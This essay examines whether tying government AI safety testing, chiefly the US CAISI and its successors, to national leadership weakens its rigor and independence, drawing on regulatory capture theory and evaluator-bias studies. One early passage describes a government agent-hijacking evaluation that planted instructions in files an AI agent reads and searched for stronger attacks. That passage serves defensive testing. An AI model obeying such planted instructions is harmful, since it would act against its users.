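# How framing AI safety testing as national leadership affects its rigor and independence

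## Who tests advanced AI, and what it means to tie testing to national leadership

Several governments now test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bodies called AI safety institutes do much of this work. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other countries followed. Officials say the testing protects the public, informs defence agencies, and helps the country win or keep a leading place in AI. Leadership framing means justifying or directing testing by its contribution to a country's competitive position. This framing may affect how hard testers look for danger in models from their own country, which dangers they look for, what they publish, and whether other countries believe them.

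The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and listed its duties. CAISI would lead evaluations of AI capabilities "that may pose risks to national security". It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The same office therefore had to look for dangerous capabilities in American models and resist foreign rules it thought too heavy for them.

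### Evaluations and the bodies that run them

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some evaluations are like exams, in which the model works through a fixed set of programming or mathematics problems and software marks the answers. Others measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives people, usually by comparing how well they do a task with and without the model. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comment on draft guidance for such studies. NIST is the Commerce Department agency that houses the US testing body.

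Security evaluations test how well a model withstands attacks. NIST (2026) described one that CAISI built to study hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) will read. CAISI's staff made a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built a system that uses an evolutionary method to search for better attacks, and measured how much searching it took to break each model. They did this because ordinary security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model will withstand an attacker who adapts.

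In any safety test, a model may pass because it is safe or because nobody tried hard enough to make it fail. Evaluators decide how many attempts to allow, which tools to give the model, how skilled an attacker to assume and what score should cause alarm. Commenting on the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, the legal research institute LawAI said the science of evaluating AI capabilities was "still in its infancy". Without a settled method, results depend more on evaluators' judgement, so any stake evaluators have in the outcome can affect the results more.

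A safety institute is a government body that does this kind of measurement, whatever its current name. It tests, advises and writes guidance, whereas a regulator can typically demand information, order changes, impose fines or keep a product off the market. Lutnick described the American position at an awards ceremony in May 2025, saying that people want somewhere to ask whether a model is safe, but "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

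Most access to models is voluntary because developers keep unreleased models on their own computers, and an institute without legal powers can test them only if the company agrees. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, leading AI companies work with the center "on a voluntary basis" to have their most capable models evaluated before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, keeps this approach. It directs agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order explicitly states that its section on this framework does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The British institute also depends on companies' cooperation, but the European Union and China have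 attached legal duties to some models or services.

### Rigor, independence and permissive findings

Rigor here means how well a test could detect the danger it targets, and how openly the tester states its method and uncertainty. A hundred easy chemistry questions may produce a precise score but reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Independence is the tester's freedom to choose tests, reach findings and publish them without approval from anyone with a stake in the result, such as a company with a product to launch or a minister who has promised that the country will lead.

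A tester can be rigorous without being independent, for example if it runs excellent tests but needs permission to publish the results. A fully independent tester may also run poor tests.

A permissive finding is a favourable verdict that an evaluator with no stake in the model's success would not have reached from the same evidence. Suppose a model completes six of the ten steps in a simulated cyberattack. One evaluator calls the capability limited, and another calls it a reason to delay release. If the first evaluator's reading is milder only because it has a stake in the model's success, its finding is permissive. A favourable verdict alone does not show this, since the model may be safe. Outsiders can rarely observe what a disinterested evaluator would have concluded, especially when the test results are confidential.

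Critics of leadership framing often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **The framing biases findings.** Testers judge domestic models more gently than the evidence warrants. Support for this would have to come from comparable evidence that received different verdicts, or from research on evaluators in a similar position.
- **The framing narrows the risks tested.** Testers concentrate on dangers that matter in a contest between states and neglect others. This could be true of an institute whose every finding is honest, and the place to look is its programme of work.
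- **The framing damages trust abroad.** Foreign officials discount the results because they suspect a commercial or strategic motive. They may do so even when the results are accurate.

### The American body's names and mandates

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST after President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the original office as focused on understanding the risks of AI systems and advising on how to reduce them. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released a strategy for the institute and announced plans for a global network of similar bodies (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*).

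Leadership framing was also present in this period. Biden's order presented responsible innovation as a way for the United States to lead in AI. The administration's national security memorandum of October 2024, which gave the institute a central role in voluntary testing, had a title that began with "Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". NIST has also long had a promotional purpose. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works with the agency, describes it as promoting "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" through measurement science, standards and technology.

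The wording became much stronger in 2025. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), the administration first considered that name for the body, whose responsibilities would stay largely the same. The name announced days later contained neither "safety" nor "leadership". In the Department of Commerce statement, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he committed CAISI to keeping commercial systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the following day, called the language "somewhat contradictory".

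Opinions differed on how much had changed. FedScoop, which covers federal technology policy, wrote that the center had turned away from the word "safety" but that its main role was "more or less the same". That seems right for the core work of testing models for dangerous capabilities. But the June statement also gave the center tasks with an openly competitive purpose, including assessing adversaries' AI systems and "the state of international AI competition".

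The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its introduction places the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as quoted from the Center for a New American Security's annotated version, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan gave CAISI many of its tasks, including evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It also offered a reason for testing American models that depends on American leadership: because US models are the most capable, the dangers found in them are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon possess. On that reasoning, a tester who overlooked a danger in a domestic model would leave the country unprepared.

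By March 2026 the competitive purpose was at the top of the center's account of itself. NIST presented five focus areas for CAISI to an advisory committee:

- supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shaping the international environment "to support the adoption of U.S. AI"
- tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI"
- supporting the secure deployment of US AI
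- protecting US AI from adversaries

Only the fourth focus area points to possible faults in American models, and even its aim is deployment. Yet the same presentation covered tests for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and draft guidelines on making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. The focus areas alone therefore leave out a good deal of the center's ordinary measurement science. A mandate's wording shows what officials want to be seen to value, but it is weak evidence of how well their staff run tests.

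The testing body's latest name change came in autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October, the testing body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The White House's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with the announcement that the country is in a race, followed by "We intend to win it."

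### Leadership language elsewhere

Other governments also connect testing with national advantage, usually in milder terms. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government headed its announcement "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change". Plan for Change is the name of its economic and political programme. One objective of the European Union's AI Act, which empowers the Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models, is to make the Union "a global leader in the development of secure, trustworthy and ethical AI". A 2017 plan from China's State Council set a target of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and called for a system to supervise and evaluate AI safety.

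The effect of framing testing as national leadership may depend on what a government wants to lead in. The EU wants to lead partly in trustworthiness, and lenient testing would undermine that goal. A government that measures leadership by market share or by the speed of new releases has less reason to welcome a test that causes delay.

### The dispute over "race" rhetoric

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, makes the best-known scholarly case against this language. It distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race, of actually racing, and of somebody winning. It argues that talk alone can do harm because it discourages careful and inclusive decisions and may provoke rivals into a real race, which tempts competitors to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that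 American claims of a race with China for decisive advantage through very advanced AI had gone beyond the evidence about what China was doing.

Both papers are mainly about states and developers. Applying them to evaluators requires a further assumption, that officials who believe every month counts will start to see a test that might delay a release as harmful to the nation. This is plausible, but neither paper measured how testers behave.

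In 2025 The Hill reported that outside observers generally did not think the administration was overstating the intensity of the AI race or the importance of winning it. One of the observers it cited was from Wedbush Securities, an investment firm, so not all of them were specialists in the subject. Commentators at CNAS developed the argument further. Vivek Chilukuri thought that the United States should "obviously" seek to extend its lead, but saw a tension between calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. Janet Egan compared AI with nuclear energy, where a few major accidents undid decades of progress, and warned that a large AI incident could damage both public trust and American leadership.

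Egan's argument makes safety a condition of leadership, and advocates of testing have used the same link to defend the institute. When Lutnick announced the 2025 overhaul, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission". In a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he attributed this to bipartisan support for keeping the US lead while monitoring the technology's risks. Leadership framing may therefore have helped a testing body survive under an administration hostile to regulation, though a supporter's welcome cannot show that the body would otherwise have closed.

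The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because competition between the United States and China can be real even if constant talk of it can distort decisions. Real competition could also affect testing in different ways. A government that fears falling behind may want quick approval for its companies' models, or it may want to know their weaknesses before an adversary does.

### Where the framing could act

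Leadership framing could affect an evaluation at six stages. The first is the mandate, which sets the testers' purpose and whom they answer to. An office that must show rising adoption of American AI has a reason to dislike bad news about it, and the pressure may grow as the office moves closer to political leaders. By November 2026, CAISSI officials were reporting informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News.

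An appeal to the national interest may persuade a company to give the government access to an unreleased model, but an agency that sees the company as a national asset may hesitate to press for more. Rivalry with another state also draws testers' attention to weapons and hacking, and perhaps away from harms that give no country an advantage over another.

When one body tests both domestic and foreign models, using the same tasks and conditions would make the comparison informative, while uneven conditions could turn it into advertising. At publication, officials decide who learns the outcome. They may have sound reasons to keep a dangerous weakness secret, but secrecy can also spare a domestic company embarrassment. The last stage is recognition, when another government decides whether to rely on the result or repeat the test. Members of the International Network, the group of safety institutes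 founded in 2024, have worked on common methods that could make this easier, but a foreign official must still decide how far to trust a tester whose own government has told it to help win a race.

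## Why an agency that must also promote an industry may judge it leniently

Economists, lawyers and political scientists have long studied regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the public agency that oversees it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Most of their cases involve agencies that issue binding rules to railways, banks or oil companies, whereas safety institutes mostly test and advise. The research is still useful because it describes several ways an agency can become lenient, some of which can happen without a company asking for anything.

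### How an industry gains influence over an agency

The best-known account is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their benefit. A rule that raises prices slightly costs each citizen too little to be worth learning about, while the few firms that profit have good reason to organise. Politicians need votes and money, and the industry can supply both. Later writers attached the phrase "regulatory capture" to this argument, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used it in the article.

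One of Stigler's examples was the US quotas on oil imports, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. The public justification was that the country needed its own supply in case of war. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served this purpose more economically, because the Treasury would have kept profits that the quotas gave to refiners. He took the choice of quotas as a sign of whose interests the policy served. If officials soften an AI test in the name of national leadership, one can similarly ask whether the country gains or only the company that made the model.

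The route Stigler described needs organised pressure. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) describes another, which depends on the agency knowing things that Congress does not. In the paper's model, Congress wants to limit a firm's profits but cannot see its true costs, so it relies on an agency that sometimes discovers them. The agency cannot invent evidence, but it can hide what it finds. Congress cuts the firm's profits if the agency reports low costs but not if it reports finding nothing, so the firm has a reason to reward silence. Congress can respond by rewarding disclosure or by reducing what the firm gains when the agency stays silent. The paper finds that interest groups have more power when they benefit from keeping Congress uninformed.

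This route requires a bargain between the firm and the agency, but not a public campaign. It fits AI testing well in one respect, since a minister who reads "We found no dangerous capability" cannot tell whether the testers found one and didn't report it.

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency makes rules on pollution and showed how an industry can dominate an honest agency. The law requires the agency to consider everything that interested parties submit, with no limit on how much they send. Companies can afford to send a great deal of technical material. Public interest groups run out of money and experts to read it and drop out, so officials face detailed objections and threats of lawsuits from only one side. Wagner argued that this can happen even when officials are determined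 to resist and the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

Safety institutes don't usually have to work through thousands of pages of comments, so overload may be less of a problem for them. But they depend on developers to explain how a model works, and few outsiders understand the details well enough to challenge the developers.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak asked why American bank regulators had so often sided with banks before the crisis that began in 2007. He suggested that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. He cited experiments in which participants favoured members of their own group even after the experimenters had sorted them at random. He also described a 2010 visit to a large financial company by staff setting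 up a new consumer protection agency. When an executive introduced himself to someone he took for a visitor, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," although this person worked for the agency that supervised the company.

Engstrom (2013) described this kind of influence as the "creeping colonization of ideas". It requires contact between the agency and the industry but no lobbying, although Kwak expected industries to exploit it when they could. People who can test a frontier model often have the same training as those who build one, so the conditions Kwak described are probably common in AI.

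Framing safety testing as national leadership can align an agency's interests with an industry's. If a government tells its testers that the country must stay ahead in AI, and the country's lead consists of products from a handful of companies, then a setback for one of those companies is also a setback for the testers' mission. An evaluator may feel this without having met anyone from the company or hoping to work there.

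### How concern for leadership can change a verdict

A simple calculation shows how this could turn a warning into a clearance. Suppose an evaluator must either flag a model as dangerous or clear it, and believes the model is dangerous with probability *p*. Let *F* be the loss from flagging a safe model (a false alarm) and *M* the loss from clearing a dangerous one (a miss). The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F* from flagging and *p* × *M* from clearing. The evaluator should flag the model when clearing it has the higher expected loss, which happens when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

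Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 10. The threshold for flagging a model is then 10/110, or about 9%, so the evaluator flags a model that is 20% likely to be dangerous. Now suppose a false alarm would also reduce the country's lead in AI, and the evaluator counts that loss, raising *F* from 10 to 50. The threshold rises to 33%, and the evaluator clears the same model on the same evidence. A false alarm about a rival country's model might do the evaluator's side almost no harm. If *F* is 1, the threshold is about 1%.

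| Model and what the evaluator counts | *F* | *M* | Threshold | Verdict at *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, leadership ignored | 10 | 100 | 9% | Flag |
| Domestic, lost leadership added to a false alarm | 50 | 100 | 33% | Clear |
| Rival's model | 1 | 100 | 1% | Flag |
| Domestic, leadership raises both costs fivefold | 50 | 500 | 9% | Flag |

The last row matters because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. A dangerous model could also damage a country's lead, for example by causing a major accident. If concern for leadership raises both costs by the same proportion, the threshold does not move. Testing becomes stricter if that concern adds proportionally more to the cost of missing a danger, and more lenient if it adds more to the cost of a false alarm, which delays a release.

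The example uses invented numbers and assumes that correct verdicts cause no loss, that all losses fit on one scale, and that someone acts on a flag. It also assumes that the evaluator estimates *p* honestly and in the same way for every model. In practice, concern for leadership could affect that estimate too, because testers who fear a false alarm may stop looking sooner. Many safety institutes also report measurements without giving a verdict, which leaves ministers or companies to set the threshold.

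An evaluator who uses the 33% threshold has not lied about the evidence, and an elected government may decide that some extra risk is worth a national lead. But readers may take "cleared" to mean "probably safe", when it only means that the danger did not outweigh the expected loss of leadership. Publishing the 20% estimate avoids this problem because readers can then apply their own threshold.

### Agencies that had to promote and police

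Several agencies have held a dual mandate to promote an industry and police it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage civilian nuclear power and also to license reactors and keep them safe. In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the commission updated an earlier study of what a severe reactor accident could do. Their estimates were worse than the old ones. The commission did not publish the new estimates, which became public only in 1973. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and gave safety and licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and energy research and development to another agency.

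The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had to promote air commerce while it regulated airlines and aircraft makers. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Later that year Congress removed the promotion of air commerce from the agency's duties and made safety and security its highest priorities. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety, and did not intend to change how the FAA was organised or what it did. Critics again accused the agency of being too close to a manufacturer after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

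Scholars studying this question have most closely examined the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior. From 1982 it leased offshore areas to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, and several million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions".

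Official investigators had already found MMS staff too close to the industry. Some employees in the revenue programme accepted meals, trips and tickets from oil companies. Employees at a Louisiana office that oversaw drilling went hunting and fishing with company staff. One of them explained that most inspectors had worked on the same platforms and that "they grew up in the same towns", which is close to what Kwak describes. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, cited the spill as an example of circumstances that suggest clear capture.

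Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar, disputed the common explanation that conflicting duties had caused the failure. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) builds on his 2012 dissertation of the same name, which examined MMS in detail. The agency's revenue collectors and drilling regulators worked in different places, with different skills and poorly connected computer systems. Until 2010, most criticism from Congress and government auditors concerned revenue collection, while the offshore regulators won awards. One would expect the opposite if the agency had sacrificed safety to raise money.

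A single division, by contrast, handled both leasing and regulation. The government had combined them deliberately because two separate agencies had previously failed to coordinate the work. Carrigan accepted that these goals could conflict, but argued that the wishes of presidents, Congress and the public largely determined which took priority. In a review of the book, the Cato Institute pointed to a 1995 law meant to encourage deep-water drilling, after which the agency was under pressure to lease more and bring in more money.

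Recorded oil spills were at historically low levels until MMS's last year, but Carrigan noted that a low spill count can hide a rare and extreme danger, and he did not conclude that the agency had regulated well. He argues that blaming the agency's structure places too little responsibility on politicians. That does little to reassure anyone worried about leadership framing in AI, because the framing is itself a political preference. If presidents and legislators could push an offshore regulator towards production, they could push an AI tester towards faster releases, even if it had no formal duty to promote anything.

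### Do agencies with mixed duties perform worse?

Carrigan also compared US federal agencies, using grades that the White House budget office gave nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and used the part of each grade that measured whether the programme had achieved its goals. He averaged these grades into a score between 0 and 100 for each agency, giving more weight to larger programmes. He counted an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

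The 38 mixed agencies scored 47.9 on average, compared with 63.3 for the 11 that only regulated and 56.2 for the 95 that did not regulate. Mixed agencies still scored about 9.5 points lower than the others, a statistically significant gap, when Carrigan controlled for budget size and for either the agencies' political leaning or the department they belonged to. Most other combinations of functions, such as grants alongside other programmes, had no clear effect.

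These results support the view that mixed duties hurt an agency's performance, but they are weak evidence of leniency. The grades measured whether agencies met their goals, so a lenient regulator with modest goals could score well. Mixed agencies also did about equally badly on their regulatory programmes (49.0) and their other programmes (48.2). If they had been sacrificing regulation to promotion, the other programmes would probably have scored higher. The grades may also reflect politics, since a Republican White House awarded them and agencies with a more conservative reputation tended to receive higher ones.

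Carrigan found signs that confusion was part of the explanation. In staff surveys, 29% of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% at other agencies. His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that the most harmful combination was having to support and restrain the same people or companies, and that this largely explained why agencies struggled.

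The American AI testing body has had this combination of roles since its June 2025 mandate. Carrigan's research suggests that such an office would do its work less well, though not necessarily that it would favour the companies. The research also gives a reason for caution about moving the body elsewhere in government, because separating functions can make related work harder to coordinate.

### What would prove capture

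*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that scholars and journalists often treat a plausible story as proof of capture. One of its examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because he predicted it would come to share the railways' view. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only what one person with a stake in the outcome expected.

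Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should meet three requirements, the first of which is to state what the public interest is, specifically enough that others could show they are wrong. A critic of AI testing might say the public interest is for tests to reveal severe dangers before the public can use a model. Supporters of framing testing as national leadership could answer that staying ahead of China is also in the public interest, and the critic would have to argue against that directly.

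The second requirement is evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. In most of Stigler's examples, capture creates new rules that protect established firms. Capture can also weaken protections or their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture, and lenient AI testing would be of this kind. The American body's mandate moved towards promoting the industry in 2025, but that does not show that its verdicts became more lenient. A critic would have to compare verdicts from before and after the change, or verdicts on domestic and foreign models that were equally dangerous.

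The third requirement is the hardest to meet. The accuser must show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, and that its actions plausibly caused a substantial part of it. Showing that companies had a motive or benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss apply this to ideas as well as rules, so a change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately produced it for their own gain. If politicians came to see AI as a national race for their own reasons, and testers grew lenient as a result, that would not be capture.

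The main study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024), drew on interviews with 17 experts. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, 13 named advocacy, 9 information management and 7 cultural capture through status. The experts worried about weak or absent regulation and about rules that favor some policy goals over others. The study is a useful record of how they saw the problem before the American institute received its new name and mandate. But it reports opinions about policy in general and did not test whether any government evaluator had judged a model leniently.

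By Carpenter and Moss's standard, capture of AI testing is unproven. AI companies have a motive and the mandate has changed, but nobody has shown that the companies' actions led to lenient verdicts. Kwak would probably consider this standard too strict for practical purposes. He accepted that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, and in a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), wrote that he would "completely concede the identification problem". He still argued that governments should guard against such influence, because rules that only prevent bribery don't address any other kind.

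Bans on gifts, limits on moving between government and industry, and public records of meetings all restrict what companies can do to testers, but they would not affect an evaluator who has never spoken to a lobbyist and sincerely believes that delaying a domestic model would harm the country. Framing safety testing as national leadership widens that gap. Researchers can look for this kind of bias more directly by giving people the same evidence and varying whose side they are on, as they have done in experiments with auditors and supervisors.

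## Measured bias when evaluators judge their own side

To estimate what an evaluator without a stake would have decided, researchers in other fields look for cases where two kinds of evaluator judged the same bank or athlete, or where someone later checked the answer. None of these studies is about AI, and some separate bias from ordinary disagreement much better than others.

### Bank supervisors who care about the local economy

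State-chartered American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. A 1994 law let the two take turns examining a bank, every 12 or 18 months, so that it would not face both in the same year. Because a schedule determines whose turn it is, any consistent gap between their verdicts probably comes from the supervisors and not from the bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010.

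Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns). Federal supervisors rated the same bank about 0.1 points worse than state supervisors did. That gap is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time, because ratings seldom change. Most downgrades came from federal supervisors and most upgrades from state supervisors.

| Change in a bank's rating | Federal supervisors | State supervisors |
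|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |
| Downgrade | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrade to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |

The two kinds of supervisor disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that depends most on an examiner's judgement, and least about liquidity (whether the bank has enough ready money).

State supervisors were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A rise of one standard deviation in the state's unemployment rate widened the gap with federal supervisors by about half. Agarwal and colleagues took this as a sign that state officials wanted to protect local jobs and lending. Inexperienced examiners also tended to be more lenient. The researchers found no evidence that corruption or the hope of a job at a bank explained the leniency, and supervisors were tougher in states where more examiners later moved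 into the financial industry. This matters for AI because it suggests that sincere concern for an economy can make evaluators more lenient even when the industry offers them nothing.

A gap between two evaluators does not show which of them is right. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials, made this point in a letter about an earlier draft of the paper, rejecting the "presumption in the paper that a harsher rating must be correct" (CSBS 2012). It also argued that state and federal examiners consult each other so much that a rating is rarely the work of one side alone. But consultation would probably narrow a gap rather than create one, and the result held when the researchers excluded the larger banks that both agencies examine together.

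The objection about harshness is harder to answer. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and a bank was more likely to become a "problem bank" later if federal supervisors had been tougher on it than state ones. But a problem bank is one that supervisors have rated 4 or 5, so this second outcome is not independent of the ratings under study. The researchers also warned that the results do not prove that leniency caused the failures.

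In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of roughly 130 large banks from national authorities, which kept the smaller ones. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) followed 43 German banks, 29 of which moved to the ECB. These banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models, which supervisors must approve. The estimates produce a "risk weight", a percentage that determines how much capital the bank must hold against the loan.

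Many German companies borrow from several banks, so the researchers could compare the risk weights that different banks gave the same company at the same time. After the change, risk weights at the banks that moved rose about 7 percentage points relative to those at the banks that stayed. Actual losses on the loans did not change, which suggests stricter supervision rather than riskier loans.

Under national supervision, the larger banks had reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrower, even though the larger banks lost more on these loans. ECB supervision ended this advantage. This is the banking result closest to the worry that a government will go easy on its leading AI companies. However, the banks that moved to ECB supervision were much bigger than the others, so something else that affected big banks in those years could explain the change. To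 check, Haselmann and colleagues compared banks of similar size and found that those with fewer domestic supervisors on their supervisory team reported higher risks.

For safer loans, the models of banks supervised by the ECB became worse at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones, while the models of locally supervised banks improved. National supervisors seem to have been more biased than the more distant ECB, but also better informed.

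### The European stress tests of 2010 and 2011

A bank stress test estimates whether a bank would still have enough capital after a severe economic shock. European authorities ran one on 91 banks in 2010, when investors were worried about government debt in several countries. According to an official explanation on the website of Malta's financial regulator (MFSA, 2019), each national supervisor carried out the test with its own banks and confirmed their results.

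Seven banks failed the European stress tests. RTÉ's *AIB & BoI pass European stress tests* reported that Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland both passed, although AIB's pass assumed that it would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. A few months later the Irish government had to prepare a rescue of both. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) summarised the criticisms of the tests: the scenario did not include a government default, national supervisors defined the capital benchmark inconsistently, and the benchmark was too easy to meet.

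A new body, the European Banking Authority (EBA), ran a tougher test in 2011. National supervisors still supplied the data, and the EBA's *EU-wide stress testing 2011* (2011) disclaimed responsibility for errors in them. Eight banks failed this time. Their national authorities publicly defended them, saying they would have passed if the EBA had counted other kinds of capital and more recent fundraising.

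FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test* reported that the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia's capital ratio fell only from 12.1% to 10.4% in the stress test's worst case, against a pass mark of 5%, and that only eight banks did better. Governments had to rescue Dexia in October 2011. According to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011), the European Commission answered that the test had been sound and that markets for government debt had deteriorated since July. Dexia's critics thought the test should have allowed for that deterioration.

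These failures are weaker evidence of national favouritism than they first appear, because no neutral supervisor tested the same banks in the same way for comparison. The ECB, not Belgium or France, also wrote the adverse scenario that Dexia passed. The purpose of the test may have mattered more. In its *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update*, the National Bank of Belgium described the assumptions and methods as "intended to restore confidence in the resilience of the banks tested". Officials who need a reassuring result have a reason to leave out the event that would prevent it, and each supervisor can then calculate the results honestly and still pass a bank that is about to fail.

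Better evidence comes from the months that followed. In October 2011 the EBA told 61 banks to raise their capital ratios to 9% by June 2012, and left national authorities to approve how they did it. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2024) found that the average bank in the exercise raised its ratio by about 2 percentage points between 2010 and 2012. About 0.8 of those points came from changes in what banks had to deduct when calculating their capital, which added no new money. Some governments helped, for example by converting tax assets that banks would normally deduct into credits with a state guarantee.

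Banks did more of this in countries where supervisors had wide discretion and where observers expected credit to tighten. This again suggests concern for the local economy. Gropp and colleagues also looked for signs that large "national champion" banks had captured their supervisors, and found none. With so few countries in the sample, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Judges, rating agencies and patent offices

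National bias is unusually easy to study in sport because several judges score the same performance. In a 2006 study, the economist Eric Zitzewitz compared judges' marks for athletes from their own country with marks from the rest of the panel. Winter sports judges favoured their compatriots, but their colleagues' responses varied by sport. Ski jumping judges offset a colleague's bias by giving the athlete lower marks, while figure skating judges appeared to trade votes.

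Zitzewitz thought the reason might be who picks the judges. An international federation chooses them in ski jumping, while national federations choose them in figure skating. Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014) quotes him as writing of ski jumping's federation, "I find that they select the least biased judges." Ski jumping judges showed less bias at minor contests, apparently to protect their chance of judging at the Olympics, whereas skating judges showed more, perhaps because their federations expected it. However, two sports are a small sample, and skating may leave more room for opinion.

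After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, figure skating's governing body began hiding which judge had given which mark. It hoped that judges would stop making deals if they could not check that others had kept their side. The change also stopped outsiders from checking the judges. Zitzewitz found in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* that a skater's advantage from having a compatriot on the panel rose slightly afterwards.

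Credit rating agencies grade how likely governments are to repay their debts, and some grade their home country's government. In *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, Fuchs and Gehring (2017) examined the ratings that nine agencies in six countries gave to 143 governments. The agencies rated their home country higher than its economic and political situation justified, by about one notch, the step from A+ to AA−. They also favored culturally similar countries and countries where their home country's banks had more money at risk.

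Fuchs and Gehring concluded that agencies were more optimistic about culturally similar countries, not better informed about them. They tested this by accounting for agencies' foreign offices and how much information each country disclosed. The estimate for home countries is based on only six of them, and on a statistical model of what each rating should have been. If the model omits something that agencies reasonably consider, part of the measured bias may be sound judgement.

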